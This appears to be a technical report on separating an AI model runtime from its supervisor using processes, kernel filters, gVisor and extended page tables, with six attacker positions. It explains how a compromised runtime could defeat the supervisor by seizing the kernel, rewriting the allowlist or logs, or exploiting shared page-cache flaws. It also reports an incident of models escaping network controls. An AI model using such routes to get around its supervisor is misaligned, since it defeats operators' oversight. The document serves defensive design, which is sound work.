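# Process isolation and extended page tables as boundaries between an AI model and its supervisor

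## Model runtimes, supervisors and the two ways to separate them

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A program called the model runtime loads the weights into memory and computes the model's outputs. When the model works as an agent, the runtime also includes the code that carries out tool calls, such as reading a file, running a command or opening a network connection. Many operators add a second program, the supervisor, which checks, logs, refuses or stops the runtime's requests. The two programs often share one computer, and the operator then has to prevent the runtime from reading or changing the supervisor's memory. The operator can do this by running them as separate processes under one operating system or by putting each in its own virtual machine.

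Suppose a model preparing a small firm's accounts outputs a tool call to send accounts.pdf to an outside server. The model runtime has no network connection, so it passes the supervisor a request that names the file and the destination. The supervisor checks the destination against a list of permitted addresses and logs the request. It then either refuses or opens the connection itself and sends the file. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor of this kind that also keeps the passwords and keys. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones when it forwards an approved request.

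For this to work, all of the model runtime's network traffic must pass through the supervisor. A runtime that can drive the network card itself can bypass the supervisor. The runtime must also be unable to write to the supervisor's memory, which holds the list of addresses, the log and the decision on each request. Otherwise it could add an address, delete a log entry or turn a refusal into an approval, all without changing the supervisor's code. Abdollahi and colleagues write that such controls are only as strong as the isolation between the supervisor and the agent. Isolation does not ensure that the list is well chosen, and if the firm permits a server, the supervisor will let the file go there whatever it contains.

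A program that runs a model can act as an attacker even if the user installed it. A web page or an email that the model reads may contain planted instructions, which the model may follow, and the model may also look for ways around a restriction on its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The models' actions ran in isolated virtual computers, but the supervised route was not the only way out, and the early escapes went through a package-management service that those computers had permission to use. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents run them without any sandbox, and so with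 neither kind of boundary.

### Processes, kernels and virtual machines

A process is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has given it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in a processor mode that allows every instruction. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode and must make system calls to the kernel to get a file, a network connection or more memory. The kernel also sets up each process's memory using a page table, which the processor reads to translate the program's addresses into physical ones and to check access rights. If the model runtime and the supervisor are two processes, each has its own page table, and no entry in the model runtime's table points to the supervisor's private memory. To pass on its request about accounts.pdf, the model runtime makes a system call, and the kernel transfers the bytes to the supervisor.

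A virtual machine is a copy of a computer that software creates, with its own memory, processor time and devices. An operating system can run on it as if it had real hardware to itself. Most of its instructions execute directly on the real processor, so little speed is lost. The software inside the virtual machine, including its kernel, is called the guest. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and decides which physical memory each may use. (The name dates from when "supervisor" meant the kernel, so a hypervisor stood above the supervisors. An AI model's supervisor is an ordinary program, not a kernel.) NIST, the American standards agency, says in its guidance on hypervisor security that a hypervisor isolates virtual machines from one another much as an operating system isolates processes.

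In the example, the model runtime now runs in one virtual machine and the supervisor in another, each with its own guest kernel. The request can pass through a shared-memory channel, a region of physical memory that the hypervisor maps into both virtual machines.

### Two types of hypervisor, and KVM

Textbooks sort hypervisors into two types. A Type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, and a Type 2 hypervisor runs on a conventional operating system, called the host. The terms date from the early 1970s, when they distinguished hypervisors that had to do all the scheduling and allocation of real resources themselves from those that could leave much of it to the host.

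Xen, an open-source hypervisor, is a standard example of Type 1. KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, is harder to classify. *ARM Virtualization* (Dall, Li and colleagues, 2016) calls it Type 2 because it runs inside an existing operating system, whereas Red Hat, the Linux vendor, writes that KVM "converts Linux into a type-1 (bare-metal) hypervisor". Intel and AMD processors have a separate mode for hypervisors, root mode, with the same user and kernel privilege levels as ordinary operation. Linux can therefore run in root mode unchanged, with KVM inside it. KVM then resembles Type 1 because no operating system lies beneath it, but it also resembles Type 2 because it is part of a general-purpose operating system. On the Arm servers that Dall and colleagues measured, hypervisor mode was a distinct privilege level in which Linux could not run without substantial changes, so KVM kept a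 small part of itself there and left the rest in the host kernel, one level down.

The blog post *The Myth of Type I and Type II Hypervisors* (2007) argued that people should drop the two terms. Products usually counted as Type 2, including VMware Workstation and KVM, place code in the host's kernel and so have direct access to the hardware, while Xen still needs a full Linux system to control it. The post concluded that the distinction has no bearing on robustness. This seems right about the labels but too strong about the designs, which differ in how much code runs with full privilege. Xen hands most device work to a special virtual machine running Linux, which, according to Dall and colleagues, can access only the memory and hardware that Xen has allotted to it. KVM's virtual devices run in the host, whose kernel can access all of the machine's memory, including every guest's. The label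 "Type 1" is at best a rough guide to how much code could change the memory tables, which is what matters for a supervisor.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A component belongs to the base if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. When the model runtime and supervisor run as two processes, the base includes the processor, the whole shared kernel with its drivers, and the supervisor. When they run in two virtual machines, it includes the processor, the hypervisor (with its host operating system, if there is one), the supervisor and the supervisor's own guest kernel, but not the model runtime's guest kernel.

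NIST draws the line in the same place. Its trust model treats everything inside a virtual machine as untrusted, including the guest kernel. It trusts the hardware, the part of the hypervisor that isolates the machines and, for Type 2 hypervisors, the host operating system. In their own design, Abdollahi and colleagues trust the hardware, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including its kernel, the policy engines, the code that serves virtual devices and the audit service. They add that all of these must process the agent's requests correctly. This condition matters because the supervisor has to read input that an attacker may have written, and memory isolation can't protect it from a bug in the code that reads that input.

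### Who checks a table and who writes it

With both processes and virtual machines, the processor checks memory accesses against tables that software wrote. The choice between them is therefore misleadingly described as one between software isolation and hardware isolation, as it often is. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), for instance, credits hypervisors with "strong isolation at hardware boundaries". The kernel writes the page tables for processes, and the hypervisor writes a second set for virtual machines, which Intel calls extended page tables (EPT). This second set translates guest-physical addresses, which the guest treats as physical memory, into real ones, a step generally called second-stage translation.

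The two methods differ in which code writes the page tables and whether an attacker can take control of that code. Suppose the model runtime is a process, and an attacker who controls it finds a flaw in the kernel. The runtime calls the kernel for every file and every connection, so there are many places to look for one. If the attacker uses the flaw to take over the kernel, which writes the page tables, they can add an entry that leads to the supervisor's memory. The processor will apply the entry because it can't distinguish a compromised kernel's table from a sound kernel's table. The attacker can then add an address to the supervisor's list of permitted addresses and send accounts.pdf there, and the log entry will look normal.

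If the model runtime and supervisor run in separate virtual machines, the same flaw gives the attacker control of the runtime's guest kernel and page tables. But those tables contain guest-physical addresses, and the processor translates them again through the hypervisor's tables, which the guest kernel cannot modify. Apart from the shared channel, the hypervisor's tables map none of the supervisor's memory into the runtime's machine. To reach the rest of that memory, the attacker must also compromise the hypervisor through the interfaces it exposes to guests.

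*SideKernel* offers a better way to sort agent sandboxes, by where the boundary is. Some sandboxes share the host's kernel. Some rely on a programming language's runtime, which keeps programs apart by controlling what their code can do. Others give each workload its own kernel inside a virtual machine. When a language runtime holds both programs in one process, the processor does not help separate them, because they share one page table. A software-only boundary is one that holds only while software sharing the model runtime's process or kernel stays correct. This is the main weakness of a language runtime, and two processes under one kernel have it too. The processor checks every memory access they make, but their separation still depends on the kernel, so their boundary is also software-only.

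A virtual machine protects the supervisor only if it separates the supervisor from the model runtime. Putting both in the same virtual machine protects the rest of the computer from them, but doesn't protect the supervisor from the runtime. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) makes this point about confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the hypervisor and the host's operator. All code inside such a machine ordinarily runs at equal privilege, so a compromised agent can access the components beside it.

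### Six attackers

Whether a boundary holds depends on what the attacker already has. Six positions are worth keeping apart.

1. An attacker who controls the runtime's process can run any code as the model runtime. This attacker can send the supervisor any request and make any system call, but has no further privilege.
2. An attacker who controls the kernel beneath the runtime writes the page tables of every process on that kernel. With two processes, one of those is the supervisor. With two virtual machines, the kernel in question is only the model runtime's guest kernel.
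3. An attacker who directs a device can make a network card, a disk controller or a graphics processor read and write memory. Such transfers bypass the processor's page tables. NIST therefore wants the hypervisor to control them as well, for example through an IOMMU, the unit that translates and restricts the memory accesses of devices.
4. An attacker who observes shared hardware reads nothing forbidden. This attacker measures, for instance, how long certain operations take, and infers from the timings what the supervisor is doing on the same chip. A leak of this sort is a side channel.
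5. An attacker who runs the host controls the hypervisor or the operating system around it. A dishonest cloud operator is in this position, and so is an intruder who has captured the hypervisor. Ordinarily this attacker writes the second set of tables too.
6. An attacker with physical access can open the case, attach probes to the memory or exchange parts.

One adversary may hold several of these positions. A captured model runtime that drives a graphics processor controls both a process and a device, and Abdollahi and colleagues allow for an agent that colludes with the host. Published threat models also differ in which attackers they cover. NIST trusts the hypervisor and so has no defence against someone who runs the host. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the host may be malicious and try to protect the supervisor from it, though they promise only to reduce leaks through shared hardware.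 Both exclude physical attacks. *Airlock* also excludes denial of service, which it could hardly prevent, since a host that schedules the processor can keep the supervisor from running.

The term "hardware isolation" is therefore too broad to settle much, so three narrower questions replace it. What does EPT add to the page tables that every kernel already writes? Which of the six attackers does each boundary stop, and which get past it through a device, a clock or the host? What can a supervisor guarantee behind a software-only boundary, when the guarantee holds only while the kernel it shares with the model runtime is uncompromised?

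## How an operating system keeps processes apart

When the model runtime and the supervisor run as two processes, the page tables that separate them are ordinary data in the computer's memory. On x86-64, the instruction set of most Intel and AMD processors, a program's address usually has 48 bits, and the kernel allocates memory in pages, usually of 4 KB. A flat table with one entry for every possible page would need about 69 billion entries per process. The page table is therefore a tree of small tables, four levels deep, and the kernel builds only the branches that the process uses. Each small table fills one page. According to TU Graz, an Austrian university, it has 512 entries of 8 bytes each, so nine bits of the address select an entry. The four indices take 36 bits, and the other 12 give the byte's position within its page.

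### One memory access, step by step

Suppose the model runtime writes one byte at the hexadecimal address 0x7F3A5C2D1E48. The processor splits the address like this:

| Bits of the address | Value here | What the value selects | Memory that one such entry controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 to 39 | 254 | an entry in the top table | 512 GB |
| 38 to 30 | 233 | an entry in a second-level table | 1 GB |
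| 29 to 21 | 225 | an entry in a third-level table | 2 MB |
| 20 to 12 | 209 | an entry in a fourth-level table | 4 KB (one page) |
| 11 to 0 | 3,656 | a byte within the page | |

Intel's *Software Developer's Manual* (2023) describes the steps. A register called CR3 holds the physical address of the top table. The processor reads entry 254, which begins 254 × 8 = 2,032 bytes into that table and holds the physical address of a second-level table. Entry 233 of that table points to a third-level table, whose entry 225 points to a fourth. Entry 209 of the fourth table holds the physical address of the page itself. If the page begins at 0x1A2B3000, the processor adds the offset (3,656, or E48 in hexadecimal) and writes the byte at 0x1A2B3E48. A flag in a second- or third-level entry can end the walk early by making that entry map a 1 GB or 2 MB page directly.

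Each entry also contains permission bits. The present bit shows whether the entry is in use. The read/write bit permits writing, the user/supervisor bit permits access by ordinary programs, and the execute-disable bit forbids running the page's contents as code. (Intel uses "supervisor" to mean the kernel.) The processor combines the bits from all four levels and applies the strictest setting. A program can write to a page only if the read/write and user/supervisor bits are 1 in the entries at every level, and an execute-disable bit set at any level forbids execution. The kernel can therefore block writes to 512 GB of a process's addresses by clearing the read/write bit in one top-level entry.

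If an entry is not present, or its permissions don't allow the access, the processor raises a page fault. It stops the instruction and starts a kernel routine, with an error code that shows whether the translation was missing or the access was forbidden, and whether the access was a read or a write. Many page faults are harmless. For example, if the kernel has moved the page to disk, it loads the page back into memory, corrects the entry and lets the instruction run again. If the process had no right to the memory, Linux normally ends the process.

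The model runtime cannot reach the supervisor's private pages, even by guessing addresses, because no path through the runtime's page-table tree leads to them. The supervisor may also use the address 0x7F3A5C2D1E48. But when the kernel switches the processor from one process to the other, it loads CR3 with the address of a different top table, so the same virtual address leads to a different physical page.

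Four extra memory reads for every access would slow programs badly, so the processor caches recent translations along with their permissions. Intel warns that after software changes a page-table entry, the processor may keep using the cached version until software invalidates it. If the kernel takes a page from the runtime and gives it to the supervisor, it must therefore edit the runtime's entry and clear the cached translations on every core that might hold one. If a kernel bug causes it to skip the clearing, the runtime keeps access that its page table no longer grants.

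### Why a process cannot edit its own table

The processor runs at one of four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. Intel advises systems that need only two levels to use 0 and 3. Linux does this, running the kernel at level 0 and every ordinary program, including the model runtime and the supervisor, at level 3.

A program at level 3 cannot edit its page table because the kernel gives it no writable mapping of the memory that holds the table. The processor can still walk the table without such a mapping because the entries contain physical addresses. The program also cannot build a false table in its own memory and switch to it, because only code at level 0 can load CR3. A process must go through the kernel to get more memory or to change the permissions on memory it already has.

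These limits don't apply to the kernel. Linux maps the machine's physical memory into its own part of the address space, so it can write to any page of any process, including the pages that hold the page tables. Processors have some settings that restrict kernel code. One makes read-only pages read-only for the kernel too, and others stop the kernel from reading programs' pages by accident or from running code in them. These settings make it harder for an attacker to trick the kernel into an unintended memory access, but an attacker who already runs code at level 0 can switch them off.

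### System calls and the filters on them

A process uses system calls to reach anything outside its own memory. To make one on x86-64, it executes the SYSCALL instruction, which switches the processor to level 0 and jumps to an address that the kernel stored in a register beforehand. The process chooses the call number and arguments, but not the address where the kernel starts running. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns to the process at level 3.

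A few of Linux's more than 300 system calls reach into other processes. Debuggers use one of these, ptrace, to read and change the memory of the program they are debugging. Page tables don't prevent this, because the kernel does the copying. Linux's basic rule lets a process debug another process of the same user, though some distributions are stricter. If the model runtime and the supervisor run under one user account, the runtime may therefore be able to rewrite the supervisor's memory without exploiting any flaw, and either way it can stop the supervisor with a signal. The supervisor should have its own account. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* likewise recommends running the coding tool and everything it starts as a separate user where possible.

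Linux has several ways to limit what a process can do with system calls. One is namespaces, which change which parts of the system the process can see. In its own process namespace, the model runtime sees only itself and the programs it has started, so it has no process number it can use to refer to the supervisor. In its own mount namespace, it sees only the directories that the operator chose. A new network namespace has no outside connection, so a runtime inside it can't reach the internet by itself. It can still send the supervisor its request about accounts.pdf through a local socket, and the supervisor, which runs outside the namespace, decides whether to open the connection.

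Seccomp filters a process's system calls. Before the model runtime starts, the operator installs a small program that the kernel runs at each system call to allow the call, refuse it or end the process. This filter can block ptrace altogether, as well as rarely used calls that lead into little-tested kernel code. But it can check only the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. When a process opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. The filter can therefore block the opening of files, but it can't allow or refuse particular files by name.

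Landlock makes that distinction with rules that list the directories and files a process may read, write or execute. Newer versions can also limit which TCP ports the process can connect to. A port rule applies to that port on every server, so it can't replace the supervisor's list of permitted destinations. A process needs no special privileges to put itself under Landlock rules, and it can't lift them afterwards.

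A container is a group of processes that the operator puts in their own namespaces, usually with a seccomp filter, limits on memory and processor time, and fewer administrative rights. Each container looks like a separate machine from the inside, but they all make system calls to the same kernel. The programs that a process starts inherit its restrictions, which matters for agents because they run many other programs. NVIDIA notes that checks inside the agent's application can't control a subprocess once it is running, and that attackers often use a permitted tool to start a forbidden one.

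The filters can be tight for a runtime that only loads weights and returns text, because it needs few system calls. But a coding agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs scripts that nobody has reviewed, so a filter that blocked all unusual calls would soon break something. Red Hat pointed out in July 2026 that running arbitrary commands is part of such an agent's normal job, so its everyday work already exposes the kernel to attack.

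### gVisor: a second kernel in user space

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, reduces the number of calls that untrusted code can make to the real kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, is a program that does a kernel's work for the sandboxed process but is itself an ordinary program to the host. gVisor intercepts each system call from the sandboxed process and redirects it to the Sentry, which has its own implementation of files, signals, threads and memory management. It handles the sandboxed program's page faults too. The Sentry calls on the host kernel only when it needs something from it, and then through a limited set of calls.

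gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels written in C. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the aim as extra defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs. If the model runtime tries to exploit a flaw in how Linux implements a rare system call, the attempt may fail because the Sentry handles that call with different code. To reach a supervisor outside the sandbox, the attacker would ordinarily have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a flaw in the host kernel using only the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make.

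The host kernel remains in the trusted computing base. It runs the Sentry, sets limits on it and, unless gVisor is using hardware virtualization, writes the page tables that separate it from the supervisor. The boundary is still software-only in this report's sense, though much harder to attack than an unfiltered kernel. System calls take longer because they pass through another program, and some software may not work because it depends on a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

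### Sharing memory between two processes

The supervisor and the model runtime may need to exchange more data than system calls can copy conveniently. The kernel can then put an entry in each process's page table that points to the same physical page, and the two entries can have different permissions. For example, the supervisor might publish its list of permitted addresses so that the runtime doesn't waste time on requests that would fail. The supervisor's entry allows writing and the runtime's does not. Both programs can read the list at full speed, and if the runtime tries to change it, the processor raises a page fault.

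A read-only mapping does not by itself stop the runtime from writing to a shared page. On Linux, shared memory usually belongs to a file, which a process uses through a descriptor, a number that identifies a file it has opened. If the runtime holds a descriptor that permits writing, it can request a second, writable mapping of the same page, and the kernel will grant it.

Linux addresses this problem with sealed memory files, which exist only in memory and have no name in any directory. The process that creates one can add permanent seals and pass a descriptor to the other process. One seal forbids all further writing, and the kernel won't apply it while any process still has a writable shared mapping. Another forbids new writable mappings but keeps existing ones writable. This second seal suits the list of addresses because the supervisor can still update the list, while the runtime can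 never gain write access.

Seals also protect the supervisor when it reads data from the runtime. The runtime could write a request with a permitted destination, wait for the check, and then change the destination. To prevent this, the supervisor can refuse to read any request whose file lacks the seal against writing, or it can copy the request into private memory before checking it. Another seal stops the file from shrinking. Without it, the runtime could shorten the file while the supervisor was reading it. If the supervisor then tried to read a page that the file no longer had, Linux would send it a signal that, by default, ends the program.

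The processor checks the write bit at every access, while the kernel enforces the seals and decides which page-table entries to write. Neither check restricts the kernel itself, which has its own mapping of the shared page.

### What the process boundary guarantees

If the processor and kernel work correctly, and the kernel's settings give the model runtime no debugging access to the supervisor, code in the runtime's process cannot read or write the supervisor's private memory, whatever instructions it executes.

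The guarantee fails once an attacker controls the shared kernel, because both the runtime and the supervisor are then compromised. Every other restriction fails too, since namespaces, seccomp filters, Landlock rules and seals are all records in the kernel's memory, and code at level 0 can change any of them. Adding more of them makes the kernel harder to attack, but none can be relied on after an attack succeeds. The supervisor can't reliably detect the takeover either, because all its information about files, processes and connections comes through the same kernel.

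Red Hat's July 2026 post applies this argument to NVIDIA's OpenShell, a product that runs an agent in a sandbox that uses Landlock and sends all outgoing connections through a proxy. The proxy refuses every destination the operator has not listed and can check which program is calling. Red Hat credits this design with stopping stolen data from leaving over the network. But Landlock, seccomp and the proxy all depend on an intact kernel, and OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share the kernel and its page cache with the agent. An attack on the kernel could therefore corrupt the enforcing program as well as bypass it.

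The page cache is the kernel's store of recently used file contents. When several processes use the same file, the kernel keeps one copy in memory and maps it for all of them, which saves space and time. A program's code usually comes from a file too, so the instructions the supervisor executes are normally in the page cache.

Red Hat's example is CVE-2026-31431, a flaw that Brown lists as Copy Fail in *Zack's Kernel News*. It let an unprivileged process change the cached contents of files. According to Red Hat, a 732-byte script exploited it every time, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. A change made inside one ordinary container became visible in every other container built on the same underlying files. In Red Hat's test against OpenShell alone, the host was compromised.

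A flaw of this kind gets past the page tables without altering them. The supervisor's entries still point to the right page and still block the runtime from writing there, but the kernel itself has changed the page at the runtime's request. An attacker can therefore break the isolation without taking over the whole kernel, by using a single flaw that lets a process alter memory it shares with the supervisor. An operator can reduce the risk from this flaw by giving the supervisor its own copies of its program, libraries and settings, stored where the runtime can't open them. Separate copies would not help against a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the kernel. For kernel flaws in general, Red Hat and NVIDIA both recommend running the sandboxed agent on its own kernel in a virtual machine, though NVIDIA does not count this among its mandatory controls.

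### What the number of kernel vulnerabilities measures

People often judge how likely an attacker is to find a usable flaw in the kernel by the number of CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. For Linux the number has risen steeply. In August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, published a graph of CVEs fixed in each release. The average from Linux 6.9 to 6.19 was about 500. Based on the graph, the Russian news report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) gives more than 1,000 for Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 for Linux 7.2. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* quotes the news site Phoronix, which puts the latest figure close to 2,000 and says Linux 7.3 may pass that.

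Kroah-Hartman confirmed that these are vulnerabilities developers fixed during a release cycle. Many had been in the code for years, and AI tools that read source code have made them much easier to find. The count can therefore rise even as the kernel gets safer.

The kernel project also assigns CVEs freely. Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often in ways that are not evident when a developer fixes it, so the team assigns a CVE number to any bug fix that might matter for security. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* reports 2,308 CVEs for Linux in the first half of 2026, against 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft. Kroah-Hartman says that Apple, Microsoft and others submit only the problems they rate as high, which makes the totals useless for ranking products by safety.

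The dates on which CVEs are published can also be misleading, because a sudden surge may reflect a backlog in reviewing them. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) describes administrators' alarm when 432 kernel CVEs appeared within two days in July. Kroah-Hartman wrote in a reply on a security mailing list, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), that he had spent part of a weekend clearing a review queue after six weeks of conferences and holidays.

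Most of the entries don't affect any given computer, because each computer uses only a small part of the kernel's source code. Kroah-Hartman estimates in the same message that about 10% remain for a "normal" system after the operator discards those in files the system doesn't use. That would be about 230 for the first half of 2026, or a little over one a day. An operator who runs the supervisor on the same kernel as the model runtime would have to narrow the number further, to flaws that the runtime can trigger through its filters and that let it do more than cause a crash. No published count is narrowed this way, and the result would differ from one sandbox to the next.

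The count also leaves out unfixed flaws, which matter most to an attacker, because the kernel team assigns numbers automatically only once a fix is available. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, a Czech security column, describes a flaw that went uncounted for more than ten years. It was in the code that sets up TCP connections, and it had been in Linux from January 2016 until it was fixed in October 2026. Researchers at Anthropic used it to run code with kernel privileges on another machine over the network. The attack took 53 minutes in the laboratory and worked only against a server using Multipath TCP, an extension that most systems don't have configured.

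Some widely used distributions still had no patch for it weeks after the fix entered the kernel. Kroah-Hartman expects language models to keep finding large numbers of flaws for at least another 18 months, and he urges everyone to keep updating throughout. Although an operator can't know how many flaws remain in the kernel that the runtime and the supervisor share, they can control how long a published flaw stays unpatched there.

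## How extended page tables add a second translation

If the model runtime has its own virtual machine, the guest kernel still decides which pages each of the guest's programs may use. The hypervisor uses a second set of tables beneath the guest's, called extended page tables (EPT), to limit which parts of the computer's memory the whole guest may use.

Before processors had hardware for this, hypervisors enforced the same limit with shadow page tables. A shadow table maps a guest's virtual addresses straight to real addresses, and the processor uses it in place of the guest's own table. The hypervisor has to intercept every change the guest makes to its table and copy it into the shadow. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes the performance penalty as large. With EPT, or with AMD's equivalent, nested paging, the processor reads both sets of tables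 itself. A guest can then edit its own table without causing a VM exit, a switch from the guest to the hypervisor.

### One access through both stages

Suppose the model runtime again writes a byte at 0x7F3A5C2D1E48, but now from inside a virtual machine. The guest kernel's page table maps this guest-virtual address to 0x1A2B3E48, as before, but the result is now only a guest-physical address. The hypervisor has put the page at a different host-physical address, say 0x25D7C9000, which is the kind of address the memory hardware uses.

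The processor finds the top EPT table through the EPT pointer, a field in the virtual-machine control structure. The hypervisor keeps its settings for a virtual processor in this structure, which takes up to 4 KB. The EPT pointer does the same job for the second stage of translation that CR3 does for the first, but a guest kernel can't write to it, while it can load any value into CR3. Intel's manual describes the pointer and the tables in its chapter on support for address translation in virtual machines.

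The EPT tree has the same shape as an ordinary four-level page table. The guest-physical address 0x1A2B3E48 splits into the indices 0, 0, 209 and 179, followed by the offset E48. Entry 179 of the last table holds the page address 0x25D7C9000, and adding the offset gives the host-physical address 0x25D7C9E48.

That is only the end of the process, because the guest's page table is itself stored in guest memory. CR3 and all the guest's entries contain guest-physical addresses, and the processor has to translate each of these through EPT before it can read the next guest table. If the guest kernel has loaded CR3 with 0x02A40000, the whole access might look like this:

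| What the processor needs | Guest-physical address | Host-physical address |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 254 of the guest's top table | 0x02A407F0 | 0x14C1127F0 |
| Entry 233 of a second-level guest table | 0x02A41748 | 0x14C30F748 |
| Entry 225 of a third-level guest table | 0x02A5C708 | 0x14BFE2708 |
| Entry 209 of a fourth-level guest table | 0x02B10688 | 0x151A04688 |
| The byte itself | 0x1A2B3E48 | 0x25D7C9E48 |

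The last three digits stay the same across each row because EPT replaces the page but keeps the position within it. The processor walks the four EPT levels separately for each row, unless it has cached the result.

### Permissions and violations

The lowest three bits of an EPT entry permit reading, writing and executing. As in an ordinary page table, an access needs the right bit in the entries at every level, and an entry with all three bits at 0 counts as absent. Unlike ordinary entries, EPT entries have a separate bit for reading, so on processors that support execute-only pages, a hypervisor can let a guest run code that the guest can't read. Intel doesn't allow an entry to be writable but not readable, and a processor that encounters such an entry reports a misconfiguration to the hypervisor.

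A write succeeds only if both stages allow it. If the guest's own table forbids the write, the processor raises a page fault, which the guest kernel normally handles without the hypervisor. If EPT forbids it, the resulting EPT violation normally causes a VM exit. The processor abandons the instruction, saves the guest's state, loads the hypervisor's, and continues at an address the hypervisor chose beforehand. It also records the guest-physical address and the kind of access that failed.

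Most EPT violations, like most page faults, are harmless. A hypervisor may allot a guest 8 GB of memory but supply each page only when the guest first uses it. When that first use causes a violation, the hypervisor fills in the missing entry and resumes the guest, which runs the instruction again. Hypervisors also leave the addresses of some virtual devices unmapped so that they can emulate the device whenever the guest accesses it. If an access has no legitimate explanation, the hypervisor can send the guest an error or stop the virtual machine.

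An unexplained violation is useful evidence for a supervisor because it suggests that something in the runtime's guest is broken or hostile, and the guest kernel can't prevent the exit. However, the hypervisor can mark chosen entries so that a violation raises an exception inside the guest instead of causing a VM exit. The access still fails, but the guest kernel handles the exception and the hypervisor isn't notified. An operator who wants these events in the supervisor's log should leave that option off for the runtime's guest.

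### What a captured guest kernel cannot reach

Suppose an attacker has taken over the runtime's guest kernel and learned that the supervisor's list of permitted addresses is at host-physical address 0x31F402000. If the runtime and supervisor shared a kernel, the attacker could write that address into a page-table entry and then edit the list.

In a virtual machine, the same entry fails. The processor treats 0x31F402000 as a guest-physical address and looks it up in EPT. The address is between 12 and 13 GB, so the lookup needs entry 12 of a second-level EPT table. If the guest has 8 GB of memory, the hypervisor has left that EPT entry empty, and the lookup causes an EPT violation. In a guest with 16 GB, the EPT entry would be filled in, but it would lead to one of the guest's own pages.

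The attacker could try loading a false value into CR3. Intel explains that with four-level paging the load doesn't translate anything, but the next memory access uses the value and goes through EPT. If the attacker switches off the guest's paging, the processor treats every address the guest's software uses as guest-physical and still translates it through EPT. The attacker can't edit the EPT tables, because the hypervisor keeps them in memory that no guest-physical address maps to. Any address the guest kernel uses therefore refers either to memory the hypervisor has given the guest or to nothing.

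This is why the runtime's guest kernel can drop out of the trusted computing base for the supervisor's memory. A Linux flaw still endangers whatever is inside the runtime's guest, including the weights, the files and the code for tool calls. (EPT doesn't check what devices read and write, which is the IOMMU's job, and it doesn't stop leaks through timing.)

Like a kernel, the hypervisor must clear outdated translations from the processor's cache. According to Intel, EPT translations may remain cached after a VM exit, and even after a guest runs its own instructions for clearing its cache. If the hypervisor moves a page from the runtime's guest to the supervisor's, it must change the EPT entry and then run the INVEPT instruction on every core that might hold the old translation. Otherwise the runtime may keep access to the page.

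### Protecting the guest kernel's code from outside

EPT permissions apply regardless of what the guest's own page tables contain, so a hypervisor can also use them to protect a guest kernel. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw often wants to change the kernel's code or add new code. Kernels mark their code read-only in their own page tables, but an attacker who can edit those tables can remove the marking. If the hypervisor clears the write bit in the EPT entries for the kernel's code pages, the attacker can't make those pages writable by editing the guest's tables.

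The hypervisor also has to stop the kernel from running code that the attacker has put elsewhere in the guest's memory. Ordinary programs run from that memory, so the hypervisor can't make all of it non-executable. Mode-based execute control splits the EPT execute bit in two, with one bit for the guest kernel's addresses and one for its programs' addresses. The hypervisor can then let programs run code from a page while forbidding the kernel to do so. Intel (2026) lists the feature in a datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors.

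Windows has a version of this protection, which Microsoft calls memory integrity. When it is on, Windows runs on top of Microsoft's hypervisor, alongside a small second kernel that the main kernel can't modify. The second kernel checks the signature of each driver and any other kernel code. The hypervisor makes the code's pages executable for the main kernel only after the code passes, and it doesn't let the main kernel have a page that is both writable and executable. So an attacker who can write anywhere in the main kernel's memory still can't make it run new, unsigned code.

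Without adding new code, such an attacker can change the record of which user owns a process, remove its Landlock rules, or link together fragments of existing kernel code. They can also bypass a protected page, because EPT permissions apply to guest-physical pages, not virtual addresses. If the kernel reads settings from a read-only page, the attacker can edit the guest's page table so that the same virtual address maps to a different page with different settings.

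Newer Intel processors have a defence against this substitution, called hypervisor-managed linear-address translation. The hypervisor picks a range of virtual addresses, and the processor translates that range with a separate set of tables instead of the guest kernel's. Another optional feature lets the hypervisor set write permission for 128-byte blocks instead of whole pages, so it can protect some of the kernel's data in a page while leaving the rest writable.

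This makes the runtime's guest kernel harder to compromise, though the missing EPT entries already keep the runtime out of the supervisor's memory without it. The filters inside that guest are then more likely to keep working, and an attacker has more to do before they can attack the hypervisor. Applying this to Linux is harder than it may sound, because Linux loads modules and patches parts of its own code while running, and the hypervisor has to distinguish these changes from an attack.

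### Counting the memory reads

The main cost of the second stage appears when the processor has no cached translation and has to walk the tables. Let the guest's page table have g levels and the EPT tree e levels. For each guest level, the processor makes e reads to find the guest's table in host memory and one more to read the entry in it. After the last guest level it has the guest-physical address of the data, which takes another e reads to translate. The total, before it touches the data, is

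g(e + 1) + e = (g + 1)(e + 1) − 1.

With four levels in each tree, a translation takes 24 memory reads in the worst case, compared with 4 outside a virtual machine. With five levels in each, it takes 35. Adding a level to both trees therefore raises the worst case by 11 reads in a virtual machine, while an extra level for an ordinary process adds only one.

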